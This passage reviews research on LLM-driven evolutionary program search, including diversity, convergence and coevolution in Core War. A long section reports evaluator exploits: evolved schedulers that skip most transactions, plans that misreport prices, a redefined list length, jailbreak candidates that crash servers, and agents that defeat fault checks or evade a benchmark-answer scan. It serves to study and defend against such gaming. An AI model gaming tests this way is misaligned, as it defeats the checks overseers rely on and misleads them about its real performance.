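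Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of models in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*. They tested 15 models on eight tasks, including planning delivery routes, fitting equations to data and writing bin-packing rules. Every model had the same starting population and the same selection rule, which drew parents from the best fifth of the population. Each model had two runs per task, and each run produced 300 candidates. Zhang and colleagues defined a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. For equations and bin-packing rules, they measured this distance between outputs, and therefore in the phenotype.

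Average novelty had almost no relation to the final score. The share of offspring that beat the parents shown in the prompt, called the local refinement rate, was a much better predictor. Candidates from strong models gathered in a shrinking region as the search went on, while those from weak models kept drifting. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B gave similarly good single answers on a 60-city route problem, but only Gemini's search improved steadily, and its candidates formed a tight cluster. Novelty raised the chance of a new best score only when the population was already concentrated.

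These are mostly correlations, so they don't show that concentration causes success. If a model often improves on the parents it is given, its offspring soon fill the best fifth of the population, and selection alone then concentrates the search. Zhang and colleagues also report that searches which set new best scores more often end with higher scores, but this is almost true by definition. They ran no neutral control, so their data can't separate narrowing caused by selection from narrowing caused by the model.

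### Protecting lineages from takeover

Islands and MAP-Elites cells both act on selection, and *CodeEvolve* tested both. The task was to pack 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and each version was run three times with the same language model. To test islands, *CodeEvolve* compared three migration patterns: a ring, in which each island exchanges programs with two neighbours; full exchange, in which every island exchanges with every other; and no exchange. Only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's published total of 2.93794. Full exchange did only slightly better on average than no exchange.

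The developers attribute the weak result of full exchange to lost diversity, but they measured only scores. Islands keep lineages separate, which preserves differences in code, but preserves differences in behaviour only if the lineages happen to work differently. Islands also can't correct a model's tendencies. The chains in *Mutation Without Variation* were completely isolated, yet the 30 Gemini chains that repeated the "small mutation" instruction still averaged fewer than two structures each.

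How the islands start may therefore matter as much as how they exchange programs. CodeEvolve asks the model for several independent first solutions, so each island has its own starting point. ShinkaEvolve, an open system from Sakana AI, starts all its islands from one program. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used it to improve programs that another AI system had written for ten programming contests. Scores rose by about 2.3% on average over 50 generations, but the changes mostly stayed close to the original algorithms. They suggest this may be overfitting to the starting program.

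ShinkaEvolve also limits takeover by choosing parents with a weight of s / (1 + N), where s rises from 0 to 1 with the program's score relative to the median, and N is the number of offspring the program already has. A strong program with s = 0.9 and eight offspring has a weight of 0.1, so a median program with s = 0.5 and no offspring is five times as likely to become the next parent. Lange and colleagues compared this rule with hill climbing, which always picks the best program. Hill climbing improved faster at first and then stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving. They plot these results without giving numbers.

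CodeEvolve compares MAP-Elites with a regular grid, MAP-Elites with irregular cells spread evenly over the feature space, and a plain population that admits a program only if it beats the worst member. Only the versions with cells beat AlphaEvolve, and the irregular cells did best. The recommended features are the program's score and running time. Both describe what a program does when it runs, so the cells preserve behaviour, but only very coarsely. Two unrelated packing methods compete for one cell if they reach similar scores in similar times, and a single method can fill many cells. Sorting by score also keeps mediocre programs in the population, so the gain may come mostly from weaker selection rather than from a variety of methods. FunSearch's groups, which separate programs by their scores on each test input, capture behaviour in more detail when there are several inputs.

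### Changing what the model proposes

To filter out near-duplicates, ShinkaEvolve uses a separate model to convert new code into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares it with the embeddings of programs on the same island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the system discards it.

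Lange and colleagues found that this filter gave much better results on a circle-packing task than accepting every proposal. Most of the benefit came from the similarity threshold, and the language-model judge added little. They plot scores but not the archive's diversity, so the gain may come just from not evaluating duplicates.

Because the embeddings describe code, the filter protects diversity in the genotype. It could let through two differently written versions of the same method, or flag a program in which one changed word reverses the behaviour, though the judge may still accept that program. The filter also doesn't make the model propose new forms more often. If 93% of proposals repeated a known form and the filter caught all of them, the system would need about 14 requests on average to get one new form.

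The filter does not guarantee a good search either. *CodeEvolve* compared its own system with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve had the worst average on eight of nine problems. However, the comparison comes from a competitor, and all three systems used the same single model, whereas ShinkaEvolve normally uses a mixture of models.

Mixing models should widen the range of code. In van Stein and colleagues' maps, programs from different models occupied different areas, so they suggest combining models, but they did not test this. Lange and colleagues compared a single cheap model, GPT-5-nano, with two mixtures, one that picks models at random and one that learns which models produce the largest improvements and calls those more often. The adaptive mixture did best, though they call its advantage significant in the text and slight in the plot's caption. Because the only single model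 they tried was a cheap one, the advantage could come from better models rather than from variety. The adaptive rule may even reduce variety, because it favours the most successful models.

Zhang and colleagues found that mixing models can lower a search's final score. They paired models that were about equally good at answering in one attempt but differed in how often they improved on a parent, and let the weaker refiner write a growing share of the offspring. On route planning and bin packing, the final score fell steadily as that share rose. On prompt writing, the effect was smaller and less consistent. This conflicts with what Georgiev and colleagues reported, that occasional calls to a weak model helped AlphaEvolve. The searches differed in budget, tasks and models, so it is hard to say which result is more general. On present evidence, adding a model for variety is risky unless it can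 also improve the programs it receives.

Changing the prompt has the largest measured effect on diversity. One line of instruction raised the average in the neutral chains from 1.7 skeletons to 140. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running neutral chains before a search to find instructions that keep producing new programs, which takes little compute because the chains need no evaluator. They tested no instruction under selection, so it is unknown whether those instructions also lead to better scores.

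Some systems vary the prompt during the search. CodeEvolve rewrites its instructions, but its published tests remove this step only together with other components, so its separate effect is unclear. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026), an extension of LLaMEA, asks the model to increase or decrease a chosen feature of the code, such as its number of parameters. In its graphs of runs, the programs shift in the requested direction while remaining quite varied. All these methods change behaviour only indirectly, by changing the code.

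### Whether convergence is a problem

A loss of diversity may do no harm if the model converges on good programs. Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to this view, since their most successful searches were concentrated and novelty by itself didn't help. Results for random mutation are also consistent with this view. It produced far more structures than the language model in the neutral chains, but FunSearch did much worse when its developers replaced the language model with random mutations.

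Zhang's successful searches converged on a small region but kept producing new programs there, since an offspring that beats its parents must be a new program. The neutral chains instead mostly returned to structures they had already visited, and often to identical programs. An exact repeat can't raise the best score unless the evaluator is noisy. A search can therefore benefit from concentrating on a small region, but it can still fail if the model stops finding anything new there.

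There is also no particular reason to expect the neutral chains to have converged on good programs. The prompt mentioned an agent in a grid world but gave it no goal, so the chains could only have drifted toward programs the model tends to write anyway. On a familiar task those programs may well be decent solutions, but then a few direct requests to the model would often produce them, and an evolutionary search would add little.

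Convergence can also help a search early and hurt it later. In ShinkaEvolve's test, hill climbing led at first and then stalled. Zhang's runs ended after 300 candidates, which favours quick refinement. A search that only refines its best programs would discard stepping stones like the harmful mutations that preceded EQU in Avida. If the leading lineage has found a way to exploit the evaluator, a narrow population will consist mostly of its descendants, which inherit the exploit.

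To find out how much the model's narrowing hurts the search, researchers would have to run one model on one task with and without selection, and record code, behaviour and scores in both cases. Gurkan and colleagues have runs without selection but no data on behaviour or scores, while Zhang and colleagues have scores only from runs with selection.

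## How candidates exploit the evaluator

A candidate that exploits the evaluator can take over a population, because its inflated score makes it the most likely to be chosen as a parent. This problem predates search with language models. The paper by Dharna and colleagues continues *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, and retells an early case from it. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues were studying how self-copying programs cope with mutation, and wanted to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster. They ran each mutant alone in a test environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs.

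Random mutation was enough to produce this exploit. Any mutant that stalled during the test passed the filter, however fast it was afterwards, so selection favoured programs that stalled in the test and ran fast outside it. A language model can produce such an exploit more directly, because it has learned how scoring code usually works and can write the whole exploit in one edit.

### Searches that misled their own judges

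Two of the newer cases that Dharna and colleagues collected come from searches that used MAP-Elites and had a trained model as the judge.

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system by Samvelyan and colleagues, evolves prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find its weaknesses. In the first version, a prompt's score was a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that the model's answer was unsafe. The search found prompts that worked on the model, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and these filled the archive. The team switched to a judge that makes comparisons instead of giving scores. They call it more resilient but give no figures.

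ACES, by Pourcel and colleagues, uses one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires, then sorts the puzzles into cells by those skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began to put comments at the top of its code that listed skills the puzzle did not need, and the labelling model copied the list. Most cells filled up, but the code in them had little to do with their labels. The team fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

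MAP-Elites did not prevent either failure. A prompt that misleads the classifier replaces a genuine one in every cell it can reach. In ACES the exploit affected the features that define the cells, so the grid showed variety that the population lacked. Both cases are the researchers' own recollections, without counts or controls, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### A scheduler that skipped its transactions

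Two papers from IBM Research document an exploit in much more detail. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., September 2026) compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks. Each system had 40 seeds per task and 200 proposals per seed, and all used the same small model, GPT-5-mini.

One task was to order the transactions in each of three 100-transaction workloads so that they finished as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time a schedule takes to finish. Before scoring, a validity check confirmed that the program had returned a proper ordering of the transactions in its list, but not that the list contained all 100. A list with a single transaction therefore passed.

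AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each of the three workloads and skipped the other 297. This cut the makespan to 46, compared with 227 for the best complete schedule. Because the score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), it rose from about 4,386 to about 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program was less blatant, completing two workloads and dropping about 45 transactions from the third.

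Oved, Pony and colleagues audited the same three systems on the same tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026). They reran the programs and credited each seed only with its best program that placed all 300 transactions. They then divided each system's result by the best of 8,000 independent samples.

| System | Transactions placed by its best program | Official score | Multiple of independent sampling before the audit | After the audit |
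|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 21,277 | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | 4,973 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 4,386 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The official scores rank the systems by how much work their best programs skipped. After the audit EvoX is slightly ahead, but the confidence intervals overlap, so no ranking is left to report. (The multiples come from the October paper, which covers only part of each run, so they do not match the official scores exactly.)

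Few seeds found the exploit. In the September paper, two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds did. In the October paper, three of the 120 seeds across all three systems produced a best program that failed the check for missing transactions. The counts agree if the third seed is OpenEvolve's, but the October paper gives no breakdown by system. Oved and colleagues left the exploits in the September rankings to keep their results comparable with earlier work, then removed them in October.

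Such a rare exploit is easy to miss in a normal experiment. A researcher who ran three AdaEvolve seeds would have had only about a 15% chance of including one of the two seeds that exploited the evaluator. Researchers usually report the best result over all seeds, so running more seeds makes it more likely that the reported result comes from an exploit.

The exploit also distorted other results in the September paper. AdaEvolve had the best average for a single seed, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But if both exploiting seeds scored close to 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three. Oved and colleagues found that AdaEvolve gained nothing on this task after 40 proposals per seed. That is probably when the exploit appeared, since no complete schedule could beat it.

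Once the exploit appeared in a seed, selection spread it. In the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring programs, more than a third of the seed's candidates, used the same exploit. Their code differed, so the diversity loss was in the programs' behavior (their phenotype).

It is less clear whether evolution also makes an exploit more likely to appear in the first place. None of the 8,000 independent samples can have used the most extreme version of the exploit, because the best sample would then have matched AdaEvolve's score. But three discoveries in 24,000 evolved proposals is a rate of one in 8,000. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would contain no exploit about 37% of the time, so its absence is only weak evidence that evolution makes exploits more likely to appear. A neutral control would show more directly how much selection contributes to an exploit's spread, but neither paper has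 one.

### A broadcast planner with its own price list

The October audit found another flaw in Cloudcast, a task in which programs plan how to send data across a network at the lowest transfer cost. Each plan includes details of the network links it uses, and the simulator calculated the cost from these details instead of from the network it had given the program. A plan could therefore deliver all the data while the simulator reported only a fraction of the true cost.

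Two of the 113 winning programs that Oved and colleagues could rerun had misreported prices. One of them was EvoX's best result, and removing it cut EvoX's advantage over independent sampling from 8% to 5%, level with AdaEvolve's. EvoX's rise on Cloudcast from last place with one seed to first with 40 was a leading example in the September paper of how rankings change with budget, but part of that rise may have come from the pricing flaw.

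Two other Cloudcast winners sent no data at all, but neither was ever in the lead. Exploits were far more common on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to a language model. The highest-scoring program failed the check in 22 of 120 seeds, in some cases while answering only 2% of requests. The logs already included the success rate, so Oved and colleagues could exclude these programs before comparing the systems. Without that filter, such a program would have won for all three systems.

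Oved and colleagues repeated the audit with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. All 118 winners on transaction scheduling placed every transaction, and three Cloudcast winners misreported their prices. The scheduling exploit may depend on the model, but if the two models were equally likely to find it, all three scheduling cases would still come from GPT-5-mini about 13% of the time.

### What AlphaEvolve's users report

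In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe exploitation as a frequent failure, though they don't count the cases. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". In Python, a programmer can define a new kind of list that returns any length, whatever it contains. If the evaluator rewards long lists and uses the length the list returns, an empty list can get a huge score.

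AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, so this exploit worked entirely through the candidate's output. Bäuerle and colleagues also describe programs that got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Another participant said that when they thought a run was doing well, often "it was cheating". These reports are consistent with the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues found in their own scoring code. Bäuerle and most of the team work on AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

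*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how another Google DeepMind team used AlphaEvolve in safety research to improve a prompt for generating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Some candidates produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so crashing the server raised a candidate's score. The team changed the rule to count a missing response as a failure, which reduced the problem. They say surprising failures like this were common.

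In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent raised its score by defeating the check for a fault without fixing the fault.

### Luck in the scores

A candidate can also score too high by luck, even if noise is the evaluator's only flaw. Suppose a search scores 8,000 equally good candidates, and each score includes normally distributed random error. The highest score will be about 3.8 standard deviations above the true value on average. If every candidate's true score is 100 and the standard deviation is 2, the winner will score about 107.6, but scoring the same program again would give about 100.

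Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, and this inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. It averages about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise for the best of 10, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Evolution makes it more harmful, because the search stores the lucky score in its archive and uses it to choose parents. Scoring each candidate nine times and averaging the scores cuts the noise to a third, but takes nine times as much evaluation compute.

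Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse. The search tried about 2,500 designs and made a large gain early on. The team attributes that gain to luck, since some random starting points for training a probe are better than others. The evolved designs also improved less on the test data than on the data used to guide the search. The team reduced the noise in the scores by training each design from several starting points.

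Their results also show that picking a winner from noisy scores can be unreliable. For each of ten probe setups, they trained many copies from different starting points and chose the copy that did best on validation data. On average, this gained only about a third of the improvement possible with perfect hindsight. For one setup, the chosen copy did slightly worse on the test data than the median copy.

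*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models improve an agent's harness, the code around the agent's model. In one run, an agent submitted the same code three times and got scores that differed by up to 2.2 points out of 100, which gave an accidental measure of the noise. If that spread is typical, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and the best of 20 equally good versions would look about 2.4 points better than it is. The top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, are only half a point apart after one run each, so their order means little. Their gains of about 16 points over the starting harness are far too large to be noise.

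Noise can also cause an agent to discard a good version. The agent that had submitted the same code three times later scored 4.3 points below its best, attributed the drop mostly to noise, and made the weaker version its final submission. Huang and colleagues consider this a mistake, and the scores support them, since even the lowest of the three identical submissions scored about two points higher than the final one.

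Luck and exploitation therefore require different checks.

| Cause of a high score | Scoring the same code again | Measuring the task in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Score stays high | Confirms the gain |
| Luck | Score usually falls | Shows no gain |
| Exploit | Score stays high | Exposes the exploit |

Repeated scoring did not catch the exploit in AdaEvolve's scheduler. Each evaluation drew a random workload, so Oved and colleagues rescored the best program from each seed to remove the noise. The scheduler kept its score because it skipped transactions, which raises the score on any workload.

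### Defences

The most reliable protection is an exact verifier, an evaluator that checks the complete answer itself. Oved and colleagues used two mathematical tasks as controls, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem (placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible). Both evaluators validate the candidate's output, and none of the 240 winners was an exploit, so the true rate is probably below about 1.3%. FunSearch's skeleton for cap sets gives similar protection.

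But candidates can exploit some circle-packing evaluators. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had agents pack 26 circles into a unit square, where the best known sum of radii is about 2.636. Some runs recorded scores above ten billion. The agents could read files, run code and edit a repository that contained the evaluation code, so they had more ways to interfere than a model that only returns a program. An exact verifier has to run where candidates can't change it, and should convert their output into plain numbers before it measures anything. Many tasks, such as judging whether an answer is unsafe, have no exact test.

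Before a run, an agent in AlphaEvolve's interface checks the user's setup against a list of exploit patterns that the developers had already seen, so new kinds of exploit are likely to get past it. Bäuerle and colleagues call the agent effective, but they did not compare experiments with and without it, and they report that exploits still often appeared during runs. Users had more success when they did short trial runs, corrected the evaluator and started again. Kramár and colleagues recommend the same routine.

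Ishibashi and colleagues added an agent that reads the code of each scored candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The system bars flagged candidates from becoming parents. They tested this with two models, and with and without a database of earlier trials that the agents could consult. Each setting had two runs and the same token budget.

| Model and setting | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with detector | Best valid score without detector |
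|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex, with database | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini, with database | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that detecting exploits helped the stronger model, but in their results it scored the same with and without the detector in one setting and lower with it in the other. For the runs without a detector, they ignored scores above 3 only when reporting the best result, so the impossible candidates stayed in the population. The search still reached 2.63599, which is so close to the best known score that detection had little room to improve on it. The weaker model scored lower with the detector in both settings. They attribute this to the tokens the detector used, but with two runs per setting, the difference could be luck. They also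 did not measure how many exploits the detector missed or how many honest programs it rejected.

The simple rule worked because it is well known that the sum of the radii can't be 3. On a problem with no known limit, a small exploit could pass such a rule, so adding a second agent might be worthwhile.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The weaker model produced no impossible scores even without the detector, which fits this conclusion, but they tested only two models on one task. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from reinforcement learning that also fits. A research team rewarded agents in the game NetHack for reaching a character called the Oracle, and one agent learned to eat a mold that makes the player hallucinate, so that nearby monsters sometimes appeared to be the Oracle. Earlier methods, which explored the game less thoroughly,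 had never found this exploit.

**Held-out tests.** *Evo-Bench* gives agents 160 tasks to work with and then scores the final harness on 448 others. Its validation score is the best score so far at each step, averaged over all steps. For all nine models, this was higher than the final score on the held-out tasks, by 0.3 to 7.8 points. Overfitting, luck, and late changes that made the harness worse could all contribute.

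Held-out data reveals gains that depend on particular tasks or lucky draws, but not a flaw in the scoring rule, because the same rule scores the new data. A program that schedules one transaction per workload would score equally well on workloads it had never seen. A measurement that the search does not optimise, such as the number of transactions placed, would reveal the flaw immediately. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking such measurements throughout a search.

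**Controls on access and answers.** The agents in *Evo-Bench* can see the expected answers to the validation tasks, so they could write those answers into the harness. Huang and colleagues run each harness in a separate environment that contains neither the answers nor the scoring code. They also scan web search results for known benchmark answers and score any attempt that received them as zero. An AI agent then reads the full record of every run for signs that a model evaded the scan. It found such behaviour in one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, and Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero. They do not report how many attempts were affected, and they did not plant known violations to measure how many the agent would miss.

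**Audits by rerunning programs.** The October audit had the largest measured effect of any defence here, cutting AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. It took about six reruns per seed instead of 200, because Oved and colleagues went through each seed's programs in order and reran one only if it would beat the best valid program so far.

An audit finds only the flaws it checks for. Running a Cloudcast plan again reproduced its false price exactly, and Oved and colleagues found the exploit only when they compared the plan with the real network. Seven Cloudcast winners could not run a second time. An audit after the run also comes too late to help the search. In the worst scheduling seed, more than a third of the proposals had already gone to the exploit. Oved and colleagues had to drop three seeds because exploits filled the entire top of their archives.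 They recommend storing how much of the task each candidate completes during the run, which would make the later audit unnecessary. If the evaluator also rejected incomplete answers during the run, the exploits would never become parents.

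## Programs evolved against one another

A search can eventually find a flaw in a fixed evaluator, and once most candidates pass the tests, the scores no longer separate good candidates from better ones. Coevolution addresses both problems by making each candidate's fitness depend on other evolving candidates, so the test changes as they do. But scores from different times are then not directly comparable. A program that beats 60% of its opponents this week may be weaker than one that beat 60% of a different set last week.

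### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, showed how well evolving programs against one another can work. He evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that must sort every possible input. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. Shorter lists are better. For 16 numbers, researchers had cut the shortest known list from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

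Hillis placed 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, and in each generation the higher-scoring half bred with their neighbours. Every network began with the same 32 comparisons as most of the best known designs and continued with random ones. Its score was the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly.

Such a sample soon stops being informative. A 16-number network is correct if it sorts all 65,536 possible sequences of zeros and ones. If a network fails on 100 of them, twenty random sequences would include one of those only about 3% of the time, so the flawed network would nearly always score as well as a perfect one. Hillis found that after the first few generations, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests. His populations also lost diversity. One solution, or a few equally good ones, spread until each filled a region of the grid. Crosses between solutions from different regions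 failed, and progress usually stopped. The best network had 65 comparisons.

He then let the tests evolve too. A "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for each one that the network at its grid position failed to sort. When a flawed network became common, parasites that exposed its flaw scored well and spread, which gave rarer networks an advantage. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

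Hillis reports the best result of each method but not the number of runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. His problem also suits coevolution unusually well. It is easy to check whether a list is sorted, so a parasite can score only by finding a real fault. The length of a working network measures progress independently of the parasites.

### How coevolution goes wrong

Without an independent measure, it is easy to mistake change for progress. Watson and Pollack (2001) illustrated this in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* with simple "number games" in which superiority is intransitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C, but C beats A. In a similar game, invented here as an example, each strategy is a pair of numbers. Two strategies compete on the number where their values are closer, and the higher value wins.

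| Strategy | First number | Second number | Sum | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 7 | B |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | C |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | A |

If C is the first champion, B replaces it by winning 5 to 4 on the second number. A then beats B by 6 to 5, and C beats A by 2 to 1 on the first number. Each new champion has beaten the previous one, but their sums are 6, 9, 7 and 6, and the search has returned to C.

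In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed a check for cycling. The researcher saves the best individual of every generation and, after the run, plays each one against its ancestors' opponents. A loss to an old opponent reveals a cycle. A strategy can pass this check and still lose to a new opponent, so Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current competitors), historical progress (against earlier ones) and global progress (against new ones). They wrote that competitive coevolution experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was a cycle in which similar strategies repeatedly disappear and return.

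Fitness can also stop distinguishing between programs. If Hillis's parasites had found inputs that every network failed, all the networks would have scored zero, leaving no basis for selection. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) calls this disengagement and proposes moderating the parasites' virulence. A test that half the networks fail is more useful for selection than one they all fail, and results on sorting networks suggest that moderating virulence helps. The opposite danger is a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating, an idea that *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) traces to a 1998 paper by Ficici and Pollack.

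Coevolution can produce new behaviour without escalation. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), digital prey that evolved alongside predators explored a wider range of behaviours as they got better at escaping. They also got better at finding food, apparently by reusing parts of their strategies for sensing and fleeing.

### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

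Digital Red Queen, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses a language model in this kind of contest. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must keep adapting just to maintain their relative fitness.

The programs compete in Core War, a game from 1984. Its players write "warriors" in a simple assembly-like language and load them into a circular memory of 8,000 cells. At each timestep, the simulator executes one instruction for each living warrior. Code and data share the memory, so a warrior can overwrite another's instructions. An instruction called DAT ends any process that executes it, and a common attack is to scatter DATs through memory for the enemy to run into. Other warriors copy themselves to many places or scan for the enemy before attacking. A warrior can also start extra processes, which share its one instruction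 per timestep. They don't make it faster, but an opponent has to stop all of them to kill it.

A run starts with one warrior. The first round evolves a second warrior to defeat it, the next round evolves a third to defeat both, and so on. Earlier warriors never change. Researchers can limit the opponents to the K most recent warriors, so that with K = 1 each new warrior fights only the one before it.

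All the warriors in a battle share one memory, and each warrior's fitness is

Fitness(i) = Σ_τ (N / T) × A_i(τ) / Σ_j A_j(τ)

where N is the number of warriors, T the number of timesteps, and A_i(τ) is 1 if warrior i is alive at timestep τ and 0 if it is dead. Each timestep therefore provides N/T units of fitness, which the living warriors share equally.

Suppose two warriors, A and B, fight for 80,000 timesteps and B dies after 40,000. Each timestep provides 2/80,000 units, split equally between the warriors still alive. Each warrior earns 0.5 in the first half and A earns another 1 in the second, so A ends with 1.5 and B with 0.5. If both had survived, each would have scored 1. If A had killed B a tenth of the way through, A would have scored 1.9 and B 0.1.

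Eliminating opponents raises a warrior's score more in larger battles. With ten opponents, a warrior that survives alongside all of them scores 1, while one that eliminates them almost immediately scores nearly 11. The score doesn't depend on who did the killing, so a warrior that hides while its opponents destroy one another scores as well as one that attacks. The winner of a group battle may therefore still lose to some of the same opponents one on one.

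Each round's search uses MAP-Elites, which keeps warriors in a grid sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, gets the warrior to improve and a short manual of the language, but no battle results. Kumar and colleagues saw no significant gain from larger models in preliminary tests. When they replaced the grid with a single cell, which keeps only one warrior at a time, the search did worse, especially in later rounds. They take this as evidence that preserving diversity matters. But the single cell removes the whole population as well as the sorting, so the ablation can't show that sorting by these two features helped. A plain population of the same size would have been a better comparison.

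Programs can still exploit flaws in the simulator, which stays the same while their opponents change. Kumar and colleagues had to add code to handle edge cases that the generated programs exploited, such as numbers that grew exponentially to enormous values.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds against fixed opponents, using a separate 1,000-iteration search for each of 294 human-written warriors. A set of evolved warriors counts as defeating a human-written one if any member defeats it.

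| Evolved or generated warriors | Human warriors defeated | Defeated or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request to the model, on average | 1.7% | not given |
| Eight direct requests, as a set | 22.1% | not given |
| All evolved specialists, as a set | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved specialist, on average | not given | 27.9% |

The gap between 22.1% and 89.1% is weak evidence about evolution itself, because the specialists took 294,000 iterations, compared with eight direct requests, and faced the opponents they had trained on. The 27.9% figure is a better guide to how a single evolved program does against an unfamiliar opponent, and it suggests that most specialists had evolved to beat only one opponent.

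Kumar and colleagues ran the multi-round experiment once from each of 96 human warriors at each history length K. They tested the resulting champions one on one against 317 human warriors and defined generality as the share of these that a champion defeats or ties. Generality rose over the rounds for every K they tried. One showcased champion defeated 80% of the human warriors and tied a further 4%. This is evidence of global progress in Simione and Nolfi's terms, since these 317 warriors took no part in the evolution.

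It is harder to show that the changing opponents caused the gain in generality. A later champion comes from many more proposals than a warrior from a single round, and each round starts from a grid seeded with all previous champions. Running the same number of proposals against an unchanging opponent would show how much of the gain comes from extra search. A second control could use a fixed group of human-written opponents, since training against several warriors at once may be enough to produce generality even if no new ones are added.

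A longer history reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted every trio of warriors in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and found 77% fewer with K = 10 than with K = 1. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates why. A player who only has to beat the previous champion can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. If all three remain as opponents, rock beats scissors, loses to paper and ties with itself, so returning to it brings no advantage.

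### Convergence without identical code

Kumar and colleagues represent a warrior's phenotype by its scores against each of the 317 human warriors, and its genotype by an embedding of its source code. Over the rounds, the phenotypes of the 96 runs became more alike, while the genotypes stayed about as varied as before.

Fitness depends on battle results, not on how the code is written. If a few styles of play work against most opponents, successful runs will move toward them from different starting points. In the grids, the best warriors on average start many processes and cover little memory, which suggests that such a style exists. The language model can write that behaviour in many ways, and each run inherits code from its own ancestors, so the code can still differ between runs. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of eyes in insects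 and mammals.

The convergence is weak and appears only when many runs are taken together. Some runs don't show it. It is also a convergence in results rather than tactics. A warrior that hides well and one that copies itself faster than an opponent can destroy it both score 1 against an opponent they can't kill, so very different strategies can have similar phenotypes.

The warriors' code as a whole doesn't converge, but the parts of it tied to success might. A simple linear model could predict a warrior's generality from its code embedding with an R² of 0.46, meaning that it explained about 46% of the variation, so the embeddings capture some of what separates good warriors from bad ones.

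All 96 runs also used the same model and prompt, so they might have converged even without selection. A neutral control that chose each round's champion at random would test this. The code stayed varied, which is some evidence against it, but a model that tends to produce certain tactics could still implement them in different code.

Behaviour also changed less and less from round to round within each run. The design produces part of this apparent novelty plateau. One of the two opponents is new in round 2, but only one of ten is new in round 10, so the best response to the whole group tends to change less. Kumar and colleagues make the same point and expected some slowing.

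This explanation has limits. The full experiment produced 1,920 grids from 96 runs, or 20 rounds per run. With K = 10, the number of opponents would stop growing halfway through, and each later round would replace one opponent in ten. Any further slowing would need another cause, such as a shortage of better programs or a model that no longer produces new ideas. At K = 1, the single opponent is replaced every round, so the growing history can't explain a slowdown.

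### Foundation-model self-play

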